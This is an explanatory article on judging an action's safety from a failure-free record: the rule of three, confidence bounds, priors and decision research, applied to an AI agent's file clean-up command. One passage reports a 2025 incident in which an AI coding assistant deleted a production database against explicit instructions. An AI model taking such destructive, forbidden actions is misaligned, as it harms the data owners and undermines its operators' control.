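# Skeptical confidence: what a long record without failures shows about the safety of an action

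## What does it mean to grow confident that an action is safe because it has never failed?

Skeptical confidence is confidence in an action's safety that starts low and grows only as the action is repeated without failure. It concerns actions whose failures, if any, are rare and too harmful to let them accumulate until the failure rate is known. Surgeons who have completed a series of operations without a failure face this problem, as do engineers who assess shutdown software for nuclear reactors. Operators of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, now face it too, because they have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

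Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers. When a disk fills up, the agent runs a command that deletes old files. It has done this 1,000 times and has never deleted a file anyone needed. Now another disk is filling up. How confident can the agent reasonably be that the next run will be safe, and that the thousand after it will be too?

"Skeptical confidence" is not a standard term in the fields that study this question. Statisticians speak of zero-numerator problems, because the numerator of the observed failure rate is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the task as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but is absent from the data so far. Reliability engineers speak of failure-free testing, in which a system must pass a fixed number of test cases without a failure. *The Unnecessity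 of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a similar term, "skeptical assessor", but for someone with a narrower doubt, about the assumption that test outcomes do not influence one another.

### What goes into the record

In each trial, the agent takes the action once and someone observes the outcome. In the running example, a failure is a clean-up run that deletes a file someone needed. A failure-free record is a series of n trials with no observed failure, and here n is 1,000.

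A record includes only the failures that someone observed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) discusses a system that survives 4,602 test demands, and the paper's first listed assumption is a perfect "oracle", a judge that reports a failure exactly when there has been one. The clean-up agent has no such judge, and the owner of a deleted spreadsheet may not look for it until the end of the financial year.

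The failure probability, p, is the unknown chance that a single trial ends in failure. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur, but its failures can still be described by a probability because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances they are or when they will arise. Bishop and colleagues recall that some software experts once rejected probabilistic talk of reliability because the same command on the same disk will delete the same files every time, but their view did not prevail. For the clean-up command, one of the circumstances that cause failure might be a team that keeps live data in a folder called "temp". The value of p then depends on how often the agent meets such a folder, so it can change when the agent moves to other servers, even though the command stays the same.

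Exposure is the number of trials, hours or miles in which a failure could have occurred. If 600 of the 1,000 runs took place on new servers that held nothing anyone needed, the exposure is only 400 runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar problem in software testing, where one pessimistic explanation of a clean test record is that a flawed test generator never produces the inputs on which the system fails.

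Most of the arithmetic also assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every trial has the same failure probability and no trial's outcome affects another's. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call independence an idealisation. They accept it for a reactor protection system because such a system has to act so rarely that nothing carries over from one occasion to the next. But a clean-up agent often works in batches. If it cleans forty servers built from one template in a single night, the fortieth run without a failure adds very little evidence to the first.

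### Three claims that sound alike

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the agent might conclude that p, the probability of failure on each run, is zero, that p is below some stated limit, or that the next run will go well. In conversation, people might express any of these conclusions as "it's safe", but each needs different evidence.

A record without failures cannot establish that the chance of failure is zero. A command that destroys a needed file once in 10,000 runs on average has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 runs without doing so (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). If the average is once in 1,000 runs, the chance is 37%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned fellow surgeons that a complication absent from a series of operations may still happen. They were writing during the boom in endoscopic surgery, when some were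 claiming series with no deaths or even no complications.

Evidence that p is zero usually has to come from somewhere other than the record. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, observe that a claim of perfection might rest on reasoning that involves no probability, whereas claiming that p is tiny means accepting that the system has faults but believing that they hardly ever matter. For the clean-up command, an argument for perfection might be that file permissions prevent it from touching anything outside a scratch folder. The record can strengthen belief in perfection, but only for someone who already gives it some chance. A fault-free system can keep succeeding indefinitely, while a long enough run of successes is implausible under any fixed failure probability above zero. That person's belief in a fault-free system therefore rises with n, as *Demonstrating Software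 Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* explains, and their confidence that p is below any given limit is always at least as high as that belief.

A failure-free record is best suited to supporting the claim that the failure probability p is below a stated limit. The operator has to set that limit, because the operator knows how often a loss would be tolerable. After n independent runs without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. That bound may satisfy an operator who can tolerate one lost file per 100 runs, but may not satisfy one who can tolerate only one per 1,000.

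While the disk is filling, the agent needs to judge whether the next run will be safe. It can easily be right for poor reasons, since even a command that fails 1% of the time works 99 times out of 100 on average. To estimate the chance that the next run fails, the agent has to weight every possible value of p by how believable it is. Bishop and colleagues show that the chance of failure on a randomly chosen occasion equals the mean of p under the assessor's beliefs, and even a small doubt about whether p is large can raise that mean considerably. Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation in workshop slides. Suppose that 90% of new, properly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but that 10% prove much worse, at one in a hundred. A passenger who boards a new model knowing nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to about one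 in a thousand, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the model is one of the worse ones.

This is also why a limit on p makes a poor forecast. Littlewood and Wright say that engineers who are 99% confident that p is below 0.001 tend to proceed as if p were 0.001, which they call dangerously misleading because the remaining 1% of belief may lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1. They prefer to estimate how likely the system is to get through a given number of future demands without failure. For an agent that began by treating every value of p as equally likely, their method gives the clean-up command a 1 in 1,002 chance of failing on its next run, but only about a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 runs without failure. Other starting beliefs would change both figures.

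### Two meanings of "confidence"

In the statistics most people learn at school or university, a confidence level is the long-run success rate of a procedure. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* gives the statistician Jerzy Neyman's definition: a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, in repeated sampling, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. An upper confidence bound is the one-sided version, a ceiling on p from a procedure that is wrong no more than a stated share of the time, such as 5%. Because the percentage describes the procedure, it does not directly give the probability that one particular ceiling is correct.

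The distinction matters when one looks only at the clean records. Suppose an operator runs each of 1,000 different commands 1,000 times, and each command deletes a needed file in 0.4% of its runs. By luck, about 18 of the commands will never fail. The operator computes a ceiling of about 0.3% for each of those 18, and all of those ceilings are wrong. The procedure still stays well within its 5% error limit, because the commands that failed at least once receive ceilings above 0.4%, so only about 18 of the 1,000 ceilings are wrong. An agent with a failure-free record cannot tell from the procedure's error rate whether it is one of the lucky 18.

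The other meaning of confidence is a degree of belief. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about p before seeing the record, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it into a posterior, which expresses what they believe afterwards. Being 95% confident that p is below 0.3% then means giving that statement a probability of 95%. Bloomfield and colleagues use probability in this sense throughout, partly because it lets an assessor combine test data with expert judgment. The assessor is uncertain both about what will happen on a given run, which p measures, and about the value of p itself. More clean runs reduce the uncertainty about p but don't make the command less likely to fail.

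The two meanings can yield almost the same number. Littlewood and Wright describe a reactor protection system that had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. This required 4,603 demands without failure under the long-run meaning, and 4,602 under the degree-of-belief meaning with a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely. The agreement depends on the prior. Winkler and colleagues find that even the priors statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance give very different answers when no failure has occurred.

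Skeptical confidence makes sense under either reading. With no trials, the upper bound on the failure probability p is 100%, and it falls with every trial the action passes. Similarly, a cautious believer starts with little trust and gains more with each pass. Which reading is more useful depends on the decision. A company writing one rule for thousands of commands can reasonably care about how often the rule goes wrong. An agent deciding whether to run a particular command on a particular disk needs a degree of belief, so it has to consider where its prior comes from.

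### The size of the loss

An action that is unlikely to fail can still be unsafe if a failure would do enough damage. Bloomfield and colleagues write that risk involves both failure and its consequence, and the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of failure, p, by the size of the loss. Suppose p is one in 1,000. If the worst outcome is a lost log file that costs $100 to restore, the expected loss is 10 cents per run. If the worst outcome is the loss of a customer database worth $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 per run, even though the command and its record are the same.

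In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted an entire production database, the live data a business runs on, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) opens with that incident. The paper scores an agent's safety as one minus the product of how often it violates a constraint and how severe its violations are on average. It leaves this score out of its overall reliability figure because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time should not earn a high mark for behaving safely the other 99%. The same caution applies to the multiplication above, since an expected loss of $1,000 per run may look tolerable to a large company even if the command could ruin a small one.

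A record without failures also doesn't show how bad a failure would be. After 1,000 runs in which nothing went wrong, the agent has no examples of the damage a failure would do, so it has to estimate that from what is on the disks and whether backups exist. Sometimes it is also easier to reduce the damage than to make failures less likely. If the agent moves old files to a holding area for a month before deleting them, it will make just as many mistakes, but most of them will do little damage.

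### The agent's judgment and the overseer's

The agent may use the record to judge its own command, or an overseer (the person or system that decides what the agent may do) may use it to judge the agent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the agent and the overseer can misread the record in different ways.

An agent can easily miss its own failures. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which studies agents that estimate their confidence from past experience, reports that failures are largely silent and hard to foresee on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from real software projects. Using experience helped only modestly. An agent that misses its failures would record some of them as successes. Rabanser and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked 14 models, released up to late 2025, to rate their confidence after each task. The newer models were generally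 better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Yet on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, most had become worse at rating their successes above their failures. A clean-up agent with this weakness could report 99.9% confidence after every run and succeed 99.9% of the time, but be no less confident after the run that deletes the wrong folder.

Early success may also lead human overseers to persist with an action after they stop believing it is the right choice. In *Confidence Freeze*, Zhang and He (2026) had 332 people make 60 choices each between two options whose chances of paying off switched during the task. Participants who had a high rate of success early on were more likely to continue with a choice that their own beliefs no longer supported. The study's index of this mismatch was 34% for them and 12% for the comparison group. Stronger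 signals that the environment had changed reduced the index from 38% to 18%. The result is only suggestive for oversight, because choosing between two options in a laboratory differs greatly from supervising an agent over 1,000 uneventful clean-ups. Still, it gives operators a reason to make changes conspicuous, for example with an alert whenever the command is about to delete a file that somebody opened last week.

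## What does a run of trials without failure prove about the failure rate?

A run of n trials without failure gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose each run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, and someone notices every failure. The chance that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 runs, that chance is 37% if p is 0.1%, 14% if p is 0.2%, 5% if p is 0.3% and about 1 in 23,000 if p is 1%. So 1,000 runs without a failure would be unsurprising if p were 0.1% but very hard to explain if p were 1%.

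Someone has to decide how improbable the clean record must be under a given value of p before they rule that value out. The usual choice is 5%, so the ceiling is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 runs this comes to 0.299%. The shortcut p ≈ 3/n comes from taking logarithms of the first equation, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 2.996, which rounds to 3. Both approximations raise the answer, so 3/n is always slightly higher than the exact bound.

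The exact bound is the one-sided version of Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that none of the other popular methods based on long-run error rates leads to the rule of three. The Wilson score method, for example, gives about 2.7/n. But a command whose p is just above 2.7/n has a nearly 7% chance of completing n clean runs, so a ceiling of 2.7/n can be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

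Exposure can also be continuous, as when the agent watches the disks around the clock and could delete something at any moment. If failures occur independently at a steady rate of λ per hour, the Poisson distribution gives e^(−λT) as the chance of no failure in T hours. Setting this to 0.05 gives a ceiling on λ of 2.996/T, or about 3/T. After 2,000 hours (about twelve weeks) without a loss, the ceiling is 0.0015 losses per hour, or about one every four weeks. The same formula works for miles driven or any other continuous measure of exposure.

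### Where the rule came from

The confidence interval in most introductory textbooks doesn't work when there are no failures. It takes the observed failure rate and adds a margin proportional to the square root of rate × (1 − rate)/n. If the observed rate is zero, the margin is also zero, which would mean that even a handful of clean runs proved the command never fails. Winkler and colleagues credit the rule of three to two publications. One is a one-page note that T. A. Louis wrote for statisticians in 1981, "Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Parameter After Observing No Successes", which addresses this case.

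The other, Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", was published in a medical journal in 1983. They wanted to correct how doctors interpret a count of zero. In one of their examples, which Winkler and colleagues retell, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report then describes 167 patients who received a new agent and had no such reaction. This doesn't show that the new agent is safer, because the ceiling on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the ceiling down to the old agent's risk.

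Eypasch and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons in 1995 because they thought surgeons were praising new techniques on the basis of small series without complications. They collected well-known reports of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports mentioned an injury to a major blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or life. The rule gave ceilings for the rate of such injuries that ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, for a series of about 25. One report had called keyhole appendix surgery "the method of choice", and Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible if they rested on single studies. They also warned that a high ceiling from a small series reflects a shortage of evidence and doesn't mean that the surgeon's true complication rate is higher.

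*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero* (1997) notes that clinical studies with no adverse events still commonly left out the confidence interval.

### How accurate is 3/n?

The approximation is poor for very short records but excellent for long ones. The last column in this table gives a correction that Richard Browne proposed in 2002.

| Clean trials (n) | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
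|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.256 |
| 30 | 0.0950 | 0.1000 | 0.0946 |
| 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0300 | 0.0295 |
| 1,000 | 0.00299 | 0.00300 | 0.00299 |

Eypasch and colleagues recommend the 3/n rule for more than 30 trials, where it is at most about 5% too high. In *Letters to the Editor*, replying to Winkler and colleagues, Browne points out that 3/n is at least 20% too high for fewer than nine trials. After three trials without failure, it gives a ceiling of 100%, which rules nothing out, while the exact bound is 63%. Browne found a correction for small samples by trial and error, and it stays within about 1% of the exact bound from three trials upwards. But it is slightly too low for 4 to about 135 trials, whereas 3/n always errs on the cautious side.

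Browne's letter also contains a mistake that inadvertently supports using easy formulas. He printed the exact bound with 0.95 instead of 0.05, which would lower the clean-up command's ceiling from 0.3% to 0.005%. Winkler and colleagues corrected the mistake in their reply but drew a different lesson from it. They argued that people should learn to think through the statistics and let a computer do the arithmetic, and that with very few trials, prior knowledge matters far more than the difference between two approximations.

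For the clean-up command, the difference between 0.299% and 0.300% does not matter in practice. Miscounting the exposure can matter much more. If only 400 of the runs could have done any harm, the ceiling is 3/400, or 0.75%.

### Other confidence levels and two-sided intervals

Winkler and colleagues call the 95% level an arbitrary cutoff, and an operator who fears a serious loss may want a stricter one. If α is the share of the time the operator is willing to be wrong, the ceiling on p after n clean runs is about −ln α divided by n. The multiplier −ln α is 3.00 for 95% confidence, 4.61 for 99% and 6.91 for 99.9%, so the ceiling after 1,000 clean runs is 0.30%, 0.46% or 0.69%. Cutting the permitted error from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, raises the ceiling by a factor of only 2.3.

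Statistical software often reports about 3.7/n for the same record at 95% confidence because it computes a two-sided interval. Such an interval splits the 5% error equally between the two ends, leaving 2.5% for the upper end, so the numerator is −ln 0.025, or about 3.69. SAS and R's *Example 10.8*, a statistical software blog post, gets this figure by computing exact limits for samples of 10 to about 10,000.

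Using two-sided intervals in general but switching to 3/n whenever the count is zero produces intervals that, for some values of p, contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The switch is appealing because, with no failures, the lower end of the two-sided interval is zero and can't be wrong, so half of the permitted error seems unused. StatPages' online calculator, *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, had a rule of this kind from 2004 to 2007, when its maintainer removed it because of the reduced coverage.

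For example, suppose a command has a failure rate p of 0.31%. Over 1,000 runs, it has a 4.5% chance of no failures, which would make the 0.3% ceiling too low. It also has a 1.4% chance of eight or more failures, which would put the lower end of the two-sided interval above p. The combined chance of error is about 6%. An operator who only ever wants a ceiling can safely use 3/n, but must decide this before looking at the record.

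### What the 95% does not mean

The derivation started from an assumed value of p and gave the probability of the record. It did not give the probability of any value of p given the record, so the result does not mean there is a 95% probability that p is below 0.3%. Even people who explain the rule confuse these two probabilities. Beasley and Tamura, in *Potential sampling error in an RCT*, write that if 1,000 subjects show no case of a drug side effect, the true incidence has "a 95% probability" of lying between zero and 1 in 333.

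Teaching notes from the University of California, San Francisco, describe a similar confusion about P-values. A P-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some hypothesis is true, but many people take it for the chance that the hypothesis is true. The mistake is essentially the same, since the ceiling is the failure rate at which the clean record has a P-value of 0.05.

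Two commands with identical records show why the probability that p is below the ceiling can't be 95% in general. File permissions confine one command to a scratch folder that never holds anything important. The other is an old version that engineers have measured, over millions of test runs, as failing 0.4% of the time, but its latest 1,000 runs happened to have no failures. Both records give a ceiling of 0.3%. Because the priors differ, p is almost certainly below that for the confined command and almost certainly above it for the old version.

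Eddings suggests interpreting the ceiling by comparing how well different values of p explain the data, which requires neither a prior nor an imagined long run of repetitions. If p were zero, a clean record would be certain. At the exact 95% bound its chance is 5%, so it is 20 times less probable than if p were zero. Eddings mentions 8 and 32 as typical thresholds for this ratio, which for 1,000 clean runs would put the ceiling at 0.21% and 0.35%.

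The ceiling is not always a good number to use in further calculations. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the ceiling of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, they found that her chance of having the disorder was only about 2%. When they instead used a best estimate of that rate, based on what experts knew about the test, her chance was about 5%. The higher false-positive rate made a worrying result easier to dismiss. An operator could make the same mistake with a monitor that raises its first alert after watching 1,000 harmless clean-ups without a false alarm. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the ceiling, is the least cautious way to treat that alert.

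### What could happen in the next 1,000 runs?

If p is at most 0.3%, the command will lose at most three needed files per 1,000 runs on average. In *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule by saying that even if none of n patients had a drug reaction, it would be quite possible for three of another n patients to have one. So three losses in the next 1,000 runs would be compatible with the clean record.

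The ceiling of three applies only to the average number of losses per 1,000 runs. Tuyl and colleagues point out that people have wrongly extended it to the number in a single batch. If p were 0.3%, about 35% of batches of 1,000 runs would contain more than three losses.

If the command loses k files over 2,000 runs and p stays the same throughout, each loss is equally likely to fall in the first thousand runs or the second. The chance that all k fall in the second is therefore (1/2)^k. For three losses that is 1 in 8, which is unremarkable. For five it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. An operator who sees five losses in the thousand runs after 1,000 clean ones has good reason to suspect that something has changed, such as the kind of server or the way teams name their folders. Iwasaki and Yoshida develop a formal test for this, which checks whether two groups have the same probability of an event.

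### Planning a test

The same equation gives the number of clean trials an operator needs to support a chosen limit. Solving (1 − p)^n = α for n gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p), which is roughly the multiplier for the confidence level divided by the limit.

| Limit on p | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
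| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

This formula gives the 4,603 demands required of the reactor protection system. For the clean-up command, an operator who wants 99% confidence that it loses a needed file in no more than 1 run in 10,000 needs about 46,000 runs without such a loss. The existing record covers about 2% of that. At 100 runs a day, the full test would take 15 months. Running the command on copies of disks would be faster and put no live data at risk, but those runs count only if the copies hold the same mixture of files as the real disks.

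Hospitals have the same difficulty, and they can't practise on copies. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital short of heart-monitoring beds that starts putting low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary ones. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3% on the risk of one. Lowering that ceiling to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a cardiac arrest, or 15 years at the same pace.

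Testers can also use the equation to work out how likely a test is to expose a fault. According to course notes from the University of York, it takes about 229 observations to have a 90% chance of seeing an event that happens once in 100 trials. Beasley and Tamura say that 3,000 subjects are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000.

A command that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. If its true failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has a 1% chance of completing 46,050 runs without a failure. A command ten times safer has a 63% chance, and one a hundred times safer has a 95% chance. An operator therefore needs some reason to think the command is much safer than the limit requires before starting a long test.

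The operator also has to decide in advance what to do if a run fails. A single failure raises the 95% ceiling on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, according to Cook's *First time seeing a rare event*. Restarting the count from zero would hide the failure, because any command that sometimes works will eventually produce a clean streak of any length. A command that loses a needed file in 0.4% of its runs takes about 13,500 runs, on average, to produce a streak of 1,000 clean runs. The operator can fairly start a new count after repairing the command, but the runs from before the repair are then no longer evidence that it is safe.

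## How does this differ from confidence built on counting failures?

The usual way to learn how often something fails is to let it fail and count the failures. If k of n trials end in failure, the natural estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. For example, a courier that loses 40 of 10,000 parcels can estimate its loss rate at 0.4%. The accuracy of such an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of failures, whereas skeptical confidence relies on the number of trials an action has passed.

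### Why counting needs failures

The standard error of k/n, the typical gap between the estimate and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare failures this is roughly (√k)/n. Dividing it by the estimate gives a relative error of about 1/√k, which doesn't depend on n. The courier's 40 lost parcels give a relative error of 16%, and would give the same error if the courier had carried a million parcels. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures.

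A courier can tolerate 100 lost parcels. But if the clean-up command destroys a needed file once in 1,000 runs, its operator would need about 100,000 runs, and would lose about 100 files, to know that rate as precisely as the courier knows its own.

With no failures, the method breaks down just as the textbook interval does, because the estimate and its standard error are both zero. An agent that has run the command three times gets the same answer as one that has run it 3,000 times. Zero is the best estimate in the sense that no other value of p makes a clean record more likely, but that is already true after a single run. The upper confidence bound, by contrast, falls from 63% after three clean runs to 0.1% after 3,000.

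### What one failure does to the ceiling

The upper bound also works for records that contain failures. After k failures, the 95% ceiling is the value of p at which a record with k failures or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time. If m stands for np, the expected number of failures, and p is small, the Poisson distribution turns this into

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

When k is zero, only the 1 remains inside the brackets, so m is 3.00, as in the rule of three. Larger values of k give larger ceilings.

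| Failures (k) | Estimate for 1,000 runs | Standard error | 95% ceiling | Ceiling for 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3.00/n | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 4.74/n | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.14% | 6.30/n | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.17% | 7.75/n | 0.78% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.31% | 16.96/n | 1.70% |

Suppose the clean-up agent has finished 1,000 clean runs and starts another. If that run also goes well, the ceiling falls by 0.0003 percentage points. If the run deletes a needed file, the ceiling jumps from 0.30% to 0.47%, and bringing it back down takes about 580 further clean runs. This asymmetry arises without a special penalty for failure, because a clean run is likely under almost any plausible value of p, whereas a failure is unlikely if p is very small.

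Before the same failure, an agent that relied on k/n would have believed the command never fails, however short the record. Afterwards it would estimate the failure rate at 0.1%, still less than a quarter of the new ceiling. The ceiling rises by only 58% because it already allowed for the chance that the lack of failures was luck.

The two methods give closer results as failures accumulate. The ceiling is 4.7 times the estimate after one failure, 1.7 times after ten, and about 1.2 times after 100. So it makes little difference which method an operator uses for an action that fails often but does little harm each time.

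### Why generic learning bounds are so loose

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, has its own ways of turning a count of trials into a margin of error. Many of them rest on Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent outcomes that each lie between 0 and 1, it states that the observed average falls below the true average by t or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

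t = √(ln 20 / 2n) ≈ 1.22/√n

After 1,000 clean runs, the observed failure rate is zero and Hoeffding's margin is 0.039, so the ceiling on p is 3.9%. That is 13 times the zero-failure bound of 0.3%. This ratio grows with the record, because doubling the number of clean runs halves the zero-failure bound but reduces Hoeffding's margin by only 29%. Reaching a ceiling of 0.3% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 166,000 clean runs.

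The inequality is loose here because its margin has to hold for every possible value of p. Observed rates vary most when p is 50%, where their standard deviation over 1,000 runs is 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points when p is 0.3%. Hoeffding's margin of 3.9 points is reasonable for a command that failed in 500 of 1,000 runs, since the exact margin is a little under 3 points. But it is much too wide for a clean record, because a command with a failure probability of 3.9% would have a chance of less than 1 in 100 quadrillion of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

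Other general-purpose bounds avoid the problem by using the observed failure rate as well as the number of trials. When there are no failures, the sharpest form of the Chernoff bound reduces to (1 − p)^n, so it gives exactly the zero-failure ceiling. Bounds that use the observed variance also shrink in proportion to 1/n for a clean record, and a common version gives about 0.9% after 1,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality is still valid for the clean-up command, but an operator who used it to decide when to give the command more freedom would wait far longer than necessary.

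### Belief that grows with failures

An agent can also start out trusting an action and lose that trust as failures accumulate. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world where one can calculate exactly how fast this should happen. In one puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the agent has a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest on 80% of attempts and the hammer does nothing. But in 5% of cases the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt looks the same, so the agent can't tell a jammed key from a changed rule.

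An attempt is certain to fail if the rule has changed and has a 20% chance of failing if it hasn't, so each failure makes the odds of a changed rule five times higher. An ideal agent that starts out 5% confident that the rule has changed becomes 21% confident after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has only one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once its confidence passes about 44%, which happens after the second failure.

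By the same arithmetic, the agent's belief changes much more slowly for the clean-up command. Suppose the agent starts by giving a 5% chance that the command is faultless and a 95% chance that it destroys a needed file in 0.3% of runs. A clean run is certain if the command is faultless and 99.7% likely if it isn't, so each clean run multiplies the odds that the command is faultless by only 1.003. It takes 536 clean runs to match the effect of one failed turn of the key. The agent's belief that the command is faultless reaches 21% after 536 runs, 57% after 1,071 and 87% after 1,607.

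An observation favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Since a safe command and a nearly safe one both succeed almost every time, each success is only weak evidence that a command is safe. If the nearly safe command failed once in 10,000 runs, it would take about 16,000 runs without a failure to multiply the odds of safety by five.

In both examples, a single observation of the opposite kind settles the question. One successful turn of the key proves that the rule hasn't changed, and one lost file proves that the command isn't faultless. But a failed key only uses up one of the agent's moves, so the agent can learn from failures. The operator of the clean-up command would learn the most from a lost file, which is the outcome they hope never to see.

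### People who rely on what they have seen

Few people work out a ceiling on the risk before they act. They are more likely to go by their own experience, which usually makes rare events look rarer than they are. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial, about 61% of people who have been through 50 trials will never have seen it.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how such experience affects choices. They gave 100 students a series of gambles for small sums. Half read the odds on a screen. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to sample the outcomes before making one choice for real money. In one problem, the options were a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, and only 36% of those who had read the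 odds took it, compared with 72% of those who had sampled.

Sampling was free, but the students typically stopped after about 15 presses, or around seven per button. Across all the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected. Recent outcomes also seemed to count for more. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half predicted 59%, so a rare loss may have little influence some time after it happens.

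Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccination. A parent may read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while few doctors have seen it happen. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a case.

The main objection is that the students were unlucky in their samples. In *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices then agreed with prospect theory, a standard account of choice in which people give small probabilities too much weight. In Fox and Hadar's own replication, 46 students judged the frequencies they had seen very accurately, with a typical correlation of 0.97. Fox and Hadar concluded that the samples contain too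 few rare events, and that people neither misjudge nor neglect the ones they see.

This objection matters for theories of choice, but it doesn't make a clean record much safer to rely on. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students counted correctly and were still misled, because a small sample often contains no failures. After seven presses without a loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of losing is 35%. A student who had worked that out would have known that the samples gave very little information about the button, and would also have had no idea how large the loss might be.

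Later evidence suggests that sampling luck is the largest cause of the gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience, but not the only one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Those who could sample freely took a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. But the gap remained in five of six problems even when the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true odds.

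Wulff and colleagues found a gap of about 20 percentage points when one option was safe and the other risky, but a much smaller gap, or almost none, when both were risky. With one safe option, the gap also grew as the event became rarer. Deciding whether to run the clean-up command or leave the disk alone is closer to a choice between a risky option and a safe one. But the experiments involved small sums and events far more common than a failure in 0.3% of runs, so they can't show how large the effect would be for a server operator.

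More experience doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) had students choose repeatedly between doors and showed them the outcomes of both doors after every choice. In the second half of the task, one group chose a 10% chance of losing 40 points over a certain loss of 4 points 79% of the time. This preference is the reverse of the caution people tend to show when they read about a small chance of a large loss, though it was not an error in itself, because both options lost 4 points on average.

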